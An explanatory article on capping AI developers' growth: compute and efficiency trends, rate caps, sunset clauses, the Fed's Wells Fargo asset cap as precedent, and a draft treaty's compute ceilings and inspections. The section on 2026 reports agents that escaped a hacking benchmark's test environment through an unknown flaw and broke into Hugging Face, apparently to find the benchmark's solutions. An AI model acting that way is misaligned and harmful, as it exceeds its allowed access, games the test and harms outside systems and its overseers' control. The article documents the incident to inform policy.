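# Limits on the growth of AI developers: caps, sunset clauses and obligations that rise with growth

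## How AI development grows and what a rule can limit

Limits on the growth of AI developers are rules that slow the growth of computing power and capability at *frontier developers*, or attach conditions to it. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Some limits are in force as law or company policy, while others exist only in draft treaties and research papers. They range from a flat ceiling on the size of a training run to a duty to publish a safety plan once a company grows past a certain point.

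Frontier AI improves because developers use more chips, they find better methods for using them, and AI systems have begun to do part of the research. A rule that restrains one of these leaves the others unrestrained, so its effect depends a good deal on how fast each one advances.

### Chips, methods and automated research

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. The total number of operations in a training run, the process that produces a model, is its *training compute*. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 over the whole period. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's model Grok 4 and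 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

The growth of compute, roughly 5x a year, comes mostly from higher spending and less from better chips. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, while the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5x a year, and multiplying the two gives roughly 5x. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

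Only part of that money goes into training. Developers also need computing power for *inference*, which means running a finished model for customers or inside the company. Outsiders can only guess at the split. For their forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that training released models would take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and similar work. If those shares are roughly right, a cap on training runs would apply to less than half of developers' computing.

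Better methods, such as improved algorithms and cleaner data, are harder to see from outside. They let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains that the usual measure is *effective compute*, which is a run's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

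Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues put it at 3x, using models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6x, but a cruder method in the same paper, which reads the gain directly off pairs of models, gives 2x to 400x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the high end. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the cheapest model to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025 and gives 16x or 60x, depending on how one averages the levels. Ho's own best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

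The data on how fast methods improve are thin enough to produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, methods would improve 244-million-fold a year. The higher estimates also measure something slightly different from what a rule-maker wants to know. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Part of that fall comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which does little for a developer who is already ahead.

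AI that does AI research is the newest source of growth. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same; "full" recursive self-improvement involves no humans. One early sign is a finding in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which its contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research organisation METR has more than 99% of the tasks automated by 2032. Ho explains that progress would then accelerate if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, because each improvement would lead to a larger one. If it less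 than doubles efficiency, progress would slow down. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

So far the measured effect on capability is modest. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmark results on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration around the same time in three of four measures. But the growth rate rose only once and has been steady since, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 is about what that rate predicts. IFP found no recent speed-up in Epoch's data as of August 2026, though Anthropic's own benchmarking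 shows its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend.

### Kinds of rule

Rules on growth differ in the quantity they hold down. A *level cap* is a fixed maximum, such as a largest permitted training run. A *growth-rate cap* is a maximum that rises on a schedule:

$$C(t) = C_0 \times g^t$$

Here $C_0$ is the ceiling on the first day, $t$ is the number of years since, and $g$ is the factor by which the ceiling rises each year. The rule is a level cap at $g = 1$ and matches the current trend at $g = 5$. At $g = 2$, a run ten times larger becomes legal after 3.3 years, whereas the current trend would reach that size in 1.4 years.

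A *compute share rule* requires a company to devote a minimum fraction of its compute to stated uses, such as serving customers or safety research. It doesn't cap total compute, but it limits what remains for building stronger models. A *waiting period* restricts automated research by barring a developer, for a set time, from using a newly trained model to develop its successors. A *capability threshold* is a measured level of ability that a developer may not exceed, or may exceed only with added safeguards, regardless of the inputs used. Its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

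A *growth-indexed obligation* is a duty that starts, or becomes heavier, as a developer's compute, capability or revenue grows. It does not directly slow that growth. If the trigger is a fixed number, many more models soon exceed it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast would be a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

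A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date, or once some condition holds, unless lawmakers renew it. Ending a restriction on training brings the problem of *compute overhang*, in which computing power that accumulated without being used for training becomes available all at once. If the compute available for a single training run kept growing 5x a year through a two-year freeze, developers could increase the compute they use in a run 25-fold the day after the freeze ended.

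### How a fixed cap wears away

Suppose a regulator freezes the largest permitted run at $C_0$ and methods go on improving by a factor of $a$ each year. After $t$ years, a run at the ceiling has an effective compute of $C_0 \times a^t$. It does the work of a run ten times larger, with the old methods, when $a^t = 10$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln a}$$

| Efficiency gain per year ($a$) | Origin of the estimate | Years until a capped run has the effect of one 10x larger | Share of uncapped growth that continues |
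|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 41% |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 53% |
| 10x | Ho, best guess | 1.0 | 59% |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 63% |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 | 72% |

The last column compares growth in effective compute under the cap with growth when training compute also rises 5x a year, on a logarithmic scale. At $a = 3$, freezing the size of training runs removes a bit more than half of the growth, and at $a = 16$ it removes little more than a third. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year even at $a = 3$. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that the amount of compute inspectors monitor has to grow over time or start out large.

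All this assumes that a cap wouldn't change $a$, but it probably would. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000x for the period. The innovations they tested explained less than 10x of it, and others in the literature less than another 10x. Much of the rest shows up only in larger runs. In an example Ho gives from their experiments, the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by 6.3x at $10^{15}$ FLOP and by 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Gains like that come from running known methods at larger scale, and a cap would cut them off. On this view, $a$ would be lower under a cap than it has been historically, and the cap would last longer. However, the claim extrapolates a long way, from experiments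 of at most $10^{18}$ FLOP to runs of $10^{23}$. The experiments also left improvements in data largely untested.

But Ho observes that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is about the closest anyone has come to testing a fixed cap, though it was not a clean test because total spending on compute kept rising. A year or two per factor of ten seems a fair working estimate, but there is a real chance that it is far too high or far too low.

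### How the subject became urgent in 2026

Proposals to slow AI go back to at least 2023. They gained force in the summer of 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers largely on their own. The best-known incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the benchmark's solutions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own.

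On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down to exist in case anyone needs them, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then outrun human understanding and control. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) named senior signatories including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier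 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

The signatories mainly complain that nobody can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be better off slowing down together, but any company that slows down first loses ground.

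Beyond that they disagree, sometimes sharply, though the text was short enough for all of them to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that survival requires slowing it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not consider the present pace dangerous and wants only the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt is better than an improvised one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States keep its lead.

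IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and suggests a narrower meaning. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for that research. Past a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making the research safer. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

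On 4 September, the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI also called on the companies to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

Later that month, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed statement from the head of a frontier developer. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He also took the Hugging Face attack as a warning about stronger systems, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The fear about the swarm is his judgement. Epoch's index does not yet show the acceleration, but an index of released models would miss any that companies have only in-house.

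Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He did not specify the rate limit, and by November others had proposed specific waiting periods and limits on capability.

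### The general case for and against slowing

The argument for slowing AI development is that safety work takes time and does not get enough at the current pace. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in his comment on the July statement that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to head off new risks, and that sooner or later they will meet a problem that takes longer. Defences outside the companies are also short of time. IFP gives the example of an engineered virus. If AI makes one easier to design, countermeasures may take longer to develop than the next jump in AI capability. Amodei adds that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world and so gave researchers little to study. Current models misbehave in ways researchers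 can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But nobody has measured how much an extra year would improve safety, and a company could spend the year on something else.

Slowing AI development also has drawbacks, the largest of which is delaying medical cures. In his own essay, Amodei says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people will die because of each year's delay. A limit also holds back the companies that obey it and helps those that don't, including rivals abroad, especially in China. Letting a regulator set the pace gives it a great deal of power over the industry. IFP worries that officials could misuse such a regulatory apparatus, for instance by concentrating power within a small set of companies. It also sees a political risk in doing nothing,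 because after a serious accident frightened legislators might resort to something as blunt as a ban on new data centres, which would also block the use of AI to fix the problem.

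## The Federal Reserve's cap on the growth of Wells Fargo

Banking offers the clearest precedent for limiting one company's growth until it fixes its controls. From February 2018 to mid-2025, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises large American banking groups, barred Wells Fargo from holding more than the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it had at the end of 2017. The cap had no end date, and the Fed would lift it only once satisfied that the bank had fixed its risk management.

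### The 2018 order

Wells Fargo had grown by pushing its staff to sell. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends* (Muccigrosso, 2025) reports that employees opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016 to meet excessive sales goals. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* also describes abuses in the bank's car-loan and mortgage units.

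The Fed saw growth as part of the cause of the abuses at Wells Fargo. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had prioritized overall growth without an effective system for managing risk across the firm, and as a result serious failures were not properly reported to its directors. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, promised that Wells Fargo "will not expand until it is able to do so safely".

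The Fed issued a cease-and-desist order under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Wells Fargo consented and gave up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court. Every director had to sign the order. The bank was also to replace four directors by the end of the year.

The cap takes up one paragraph of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018). At the end of each quarter, the bank had to satisfy

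$$\frac{A_q + A_{q-1}}{2} \le A_{\text{end 2017}}$$

where $A_q$ is its average total assets during the quarter and $A_{q-1}$ is the same figure for the quarter before. Large bank groups already report these numbers to the Fed every three months on a standard form. Averaging over two quarters left room for a temporary bulge, so that after a quarter at $1.90 trillion the bank could run at $2.00 trillion for the next one. It could also go over the limit with the Fed's written approval. The order did not forbid any line of business. Wells Fargo could go on taking deposits and making loans, and it could choose what to shrink.

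Within 60 days the bank had to submit two plans. The first dealt with the board of directors and how it would hold senior managers to account, including by setting up a risk department independent of the business lines and making pay depend on conduct. The second dealt with compliance and operational risk, which is the risk of losses from causes such as failed processes and staff misconduct. It had to cover testing of controls, forecasts of losses under stress, and a review of how the bank compensated customers it had harmed. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed would then review the improvements by 30 September 2018, and later review whether they worked and would last.

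To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo needed the Fed's written acceptance of both plans. It then had to put them into practice and complete the first outside review to the Fed's satisfaction. The second review was needed only to end the rest of the order.

### Seven years to release

The bank's executives at first expected to comply by the end of 2018, according to Starling Insights' *Wells Fargo asset cap will likely extend into 2025*. But the Fed did not lift the cap until 30 May 2025, and it announced the change on 3 June.

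Under the 2018 order, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco could lift the cap if the Fed's director of supervision agreed. But that year Jerome Powell, who succeeded Yellen as chair, promised Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Fed's full Board of Governors would vote on it. While the cap was still in force, Warren wrote to the Fed that continuing violations showed Wells Fargo had made no meaningful reforms, and that even holding a vote would set a dangerous precedent. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* records that the Board nevertheless found the conditions for lifting the cap met, on the recommendation of the San Francisco Fed and the director. The Federal Reserve (2025) explained that it had relied on the outside reviews and on its own assessment of Wells Fargo's governance and risk management. It kept the order's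 other requirements in place until March 2026, when it ended the whole action after the second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of supervision, thought the bank had met the required standard, and he credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, in remarks reproduced in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap's contribution to the repairs is hard to separate from the effect of other regulatory action, since Wells Fargo at one time faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. Muccigrosso also notes that less than a year before its release from the cap, the bank had to reach an agreement with another regulator over weak controls against money laundering. The case is decent evidence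 that a supervisor can keep a growth limit in place for years until it is satisfied, but weaker evidence that such a limit makes a company fix itself quickly.

### Where the growth went

The cap succeeded in limiting Wells Fargo's size. The bank ended 2018 with $1.895 trillion in assets, 3% less than a year earlier, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* finds that the other large US banks grew by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to the first quarter of 2025, while Wells Fargo's size barely changed. JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion and Bank of America about $1 trillion, according to Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*.

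To stay under the cap, Wells Fargo gave up the business it valued least. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018 because of the cap. Its average deposits fell by $42.7 billion that year, while its average loans fell by only $5.5 billion. Siddharth Vij, who teaches finance at the University of Georgia, co-wrote *Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility*, a study of the cap. He told Muccigrosso that Wells Fargo kept the deposits of households and small retail customers and let larger corporate and commercial deposits go, many of them to regional banks. The study puts the bank's loss at 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits.

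A limit on total assets also leaves a bank free to hold riskier ones. Regulators weight each asset by its risk. At Wells Fargo, the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% during 2018, while other large US banks became less risky, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. The rise was small, and the bank's risk-weighted assets still fell in dollar terms. The rise also doesn't seem to have lasted, since the bank's ratio lagged behind its rivals' over the full seven years of the cap.

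At times the cap hardly mattered. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* reports that, more than five years after the cap was imposed, chief executive Charlie Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of trends in deposits and loan demand. He said it had been one before and would be again. A Citigroup analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* thought economic uncertainty and weak loan demand had held back new business in early 2025 more than the cap had.

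In the spring of 2020, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered $350 billion in loans to help small businesses keep paying their staff through the pandemic. Michelle Price of Reuters reported that Wells Fargo, a major lender to small businesses, said on a Sunday in April that the cap meant it could take only $10 billion of applications. By Wednesday the Federal Reserve (2020) had agreed not to count these loans, or loans under a similar programme of its own, towards the cap. In return, the bank had to pass the benefits to the US Treasury or to approved non-profits that support small businesses. The Fed could respond in three days because it had kept the power to make exceptions.

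Figures for lost profit are much shakier than these, because they depend on guesses about what Wells Fargo would have earned without the cap:

- In February 2018 the bank itself forecast that the cap would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, as Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, reported. That was less than 2% of its profit the year before, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo when bank needs to step on gas*.
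- By August 2020 Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) put the cumulative loss at roughly $4 billion, "by one method of estimating".
- The bank's net interest income, which is what it earns on loans and securities less what it pays for funding, fell 18% in the second quarter of 2020. The fall is a reported figure. The view that it might have been half as large without the cap was an estimate by the chief financial officer, John Shrewsberry.

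Bloomberg also noted that the bank had lost more than $200 billion in market value since the cap began. But much of the drop came in 2020, when the pandemic hit and interest rates fell, and nobody has shown how much of the drop the cap caused.

Wells Fargo grew steadily after the cap was lifted. Its total assets rose by $82 billion, about 4%, in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. In March 2026, the bank reported total assets of about $2.1 trillion (Wells Fargo, 2026).

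### The automatic limit on weak banks

The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo was discretionary. US law also automatically limits the growth of any insured bank that is short of capital. Congress added this limit in 1991, after a wave of bank failures, as section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1831o).

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund have to. If a bank with $4 of capital for every $100 of assets expands its assets by 10% without raising more capital, its ratio of capital to assets falls from 4% to 3.6%. Stopping growth therefore prevents a weak bank from reducing its ratio further in this way.

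| Status of the bank | Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Average assets may not rise from one quarter to the next, unless the regulator has accepted a plan to restore capital, the growth fits the plan and the capital ratio is rising fast enough |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The same limit, and the regulator must take at least one further step from a list that includes a stricter growth limit or forced shrinkage |
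| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Regulators also apply ratios based on risk-weighted assets, and a bank can fall into either of the first two categories on those alone.

The first growth limit applies automatically. At the next stage the regulator must act but can choose another measure from the list. Fixed triggers like these make it harder for officials to ignore a failing bank's growth, and they treat every bank alike. However, they depend entirely on the capital ratio, and a bank's accounts may show a loss long after the bad lending that caused it. They also would not have restricted Wells Fargo, because its problems were with its controls rather than its capital.

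### What would carry over to AI developers

The same design could be applied to AI, though this is an inference from the banking case, since no regulator has tried it on a frontier developer. Suppose a company's agents break out of a test environment and attack outside computers. A supervisor could freeze the size of the company's largest permitted training run until outside evaluators confirm that its containment works. Customers would keep the models they already use. The supervisor would not have to decide how fast AI as a whole should advance or guess how long the repairs will take. The company would have to show that it is safe to grow, and would have a strong commercial reason to show this quickly.

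A regulator could also require two outside reviews, the first to help decide whether to lift the cap and the second to check that the repairs last. The Fed made narrow exceptions to its cap, and an AI supervisor might do the same, for example to let a developer use extra computing power to fix a security flaw.

The Fed's measure of growth is harder to apply to AI developers. Total assets are a defined figure that banks report every quarter. A developer could report its training compute in much the same way, but there is no agreed measure of capability. Inflation also made the Fed's fixed dollar limit a little tighter every year, whereas better methods make a fixed limit on compute looser. A rule modeled on section 38 would be even harder to write, because nobody has a counterpart to the capital ratio that reliably falls when a developer's growth outpaces its safety work.

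Evaluators would have less to go on when deciding whether a developer had met the release condition. In 2018 the Fed already had rules on how a large bank should manage risk and examiners who knew Wells Fargo, and the process still took more than seven years. With less settled standards, a supervisor could keep an AI developer frozen almost indefinitely, or could let it go after a review that proves little. (Proposals for temporary bans on AI development raise the same problem when they make the end of the ban conditional.)

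Delay in getting a cap lifted would also harm an AI developer far more than it harmed Wells Fargo, which remained one of the four largest banks in the country after 7.3 years under its cap. If the training compute of leading models grows 5x a year, a developer frozen at its current level would be behind by a factor of five after one year and about 130,000 after 7.3 years. Even a developer that met the original deadline for the first outside review, eight months after the order, would be behind by a factor of nearly three. That gives a supervisor great leverage, but it may also make officials reluctant to impose a full freeze. A cap on the growth rate would be a milder sanction.

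The largest difference between capping Wells Fargo and capping an AI developer is the effect of growth at rivals. The Fed wanted to fix one badly run bank, and deposits could move to JPMorgan or a regional bank without undermining that aim. *Heterogeneous Competition in Banking* (Heitz and Kandrac, 2024) studies a rule that pushed in the other direction, requiring some banks in Indiana to lend more relative to their deposits. Those banks made many more mortgage loans, but local competitors outside the rule made fewer, and total lending rose only modestly. Neither group changed its commercial property lending much. If AI customers, researchers and chips moved as easily as Indiana mortgages, a cap on one developer would discipline that developer but do little to slow the field. That may be enough if the danger comes from one company's poor security, but not if it comes from how capable the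 models are, because other developers would go on building equally capable models.

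## Ceilings on training compute in a draft treaty

A treaty that set the same ceiling for every developer in every country would, at least on paper, also bind the rivals that a cap on one company leaves free. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, drafted such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

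Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they call its numbers best guesses. They also acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They argue that the treaty is justified despite these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, a risk governments would not tolerate from any other technology. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a few years' pause would be enough, will find the drawbacks too great.

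### The limits

The treaty limits both training runs and the clusters of chips that could carry them out. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| What the treaty covers | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | States must prevent it |
| Further training of a finished model | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | States must prevent it |
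| Permitted training runs | Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | The developer needs approval first, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Small training runs | Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No oversight |
| Clusters of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep them in a declared and monitored facility |

The main ceiling is very low. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as it allows, and DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, used three times as much. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the ceiling. People could still use them, because the treaty restricts only training, not inference. But nobody could improve them much, since all further training of an older model falls under the stricter limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP.

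Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They therefore set the compute limit at a level where they believe current methods produce harmless models, with some room for methods to improve. Limits below the existing maximum have precedents in arms control, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The draft AI treaty would let its technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, medicine and self-driving cars.

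The cluster limit follows from the limits on training. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would reach the lower training threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week and the upper threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

### Changing the limits and ending the treaty

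An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds. If delay would endanger security, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. Because methods keep improving, the same ceiling would allow increasingly capable models while the Council was deadlocked.

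The treaty has no end date. Its articles do not specify what would allow the ceiling to rise, whereas the Fed's order against Wells Fargo listed the plans and reviews that would lift the cap. The commentary suggests some conditions: years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The parties would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

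A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Such clauses are common in arms control, but this one has an unusual condition that the country must first hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying, particularly in a crisis bad enough to make them leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

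### How inspectors would enforce the limits

Enforcement would start with existing chips. Each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, register it within 120 days and open it to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but small clusters might have to move. Governments would search for clusters using compulsory reports, sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informers.

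Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their appendix allows two years to register the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

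New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty would normally receive no AI chips. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. China's efforts to build its own supply chain complicate this plan, and Taiwan's status would probably require a side agreement, like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections.

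Inside the data centres, inspectors would have to work out whether chips are serving customers or training a model. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would allow a model to run but not to be trained, because training needs far more bandwidth with the methods of 2025. If inspectors still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think robust versions are two to five years away.

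To train a model in the monitored band, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site, check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and approve it in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Each country could therefore veto training runs by the other's companies, even for models far below today's frontier.

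To detect secret projects, the treaty relies on spying, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Member states would offer whistleblowers asylum. Once the Council calls a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. But the Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent verification and see everything the technical body collects.

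Punishment would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, member states could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. This threat may deter a small state, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers.

An open violation could also succeed quickly, because the data centres would still exist. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's in about two months. The same chips would create a compute overhang if the treaty ended. They considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

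### Higher and movable ceilings

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* reportedly puts the ceiling at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit. That is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so every known model would stay legal. If frontier training compute grew 5x a year, it would go from Grok 4's level to the ceiling in about five months.

A ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would also be far easier to verify. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to reach it. To preserve the treaty's two-year margin, inspectors would only have to find clusters of more than 16,000 H100-equivalents, which intelligence services can probably do already. The drawback is that this ceiling leaves no safety margin. If models near today's frontier can already do serious harm or speed up AI research, a ceiling above them comes too late.

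Other designs let the ceiling move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise it. The panel would track how much compute developers need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests, and adjust the ceiling when that amount falls. Tamper-proof counters in the chips would help enforce the ceiling. This ceiling would mostly move down, to keep capability roughly constant, whereas a growth-rate cap moves up.

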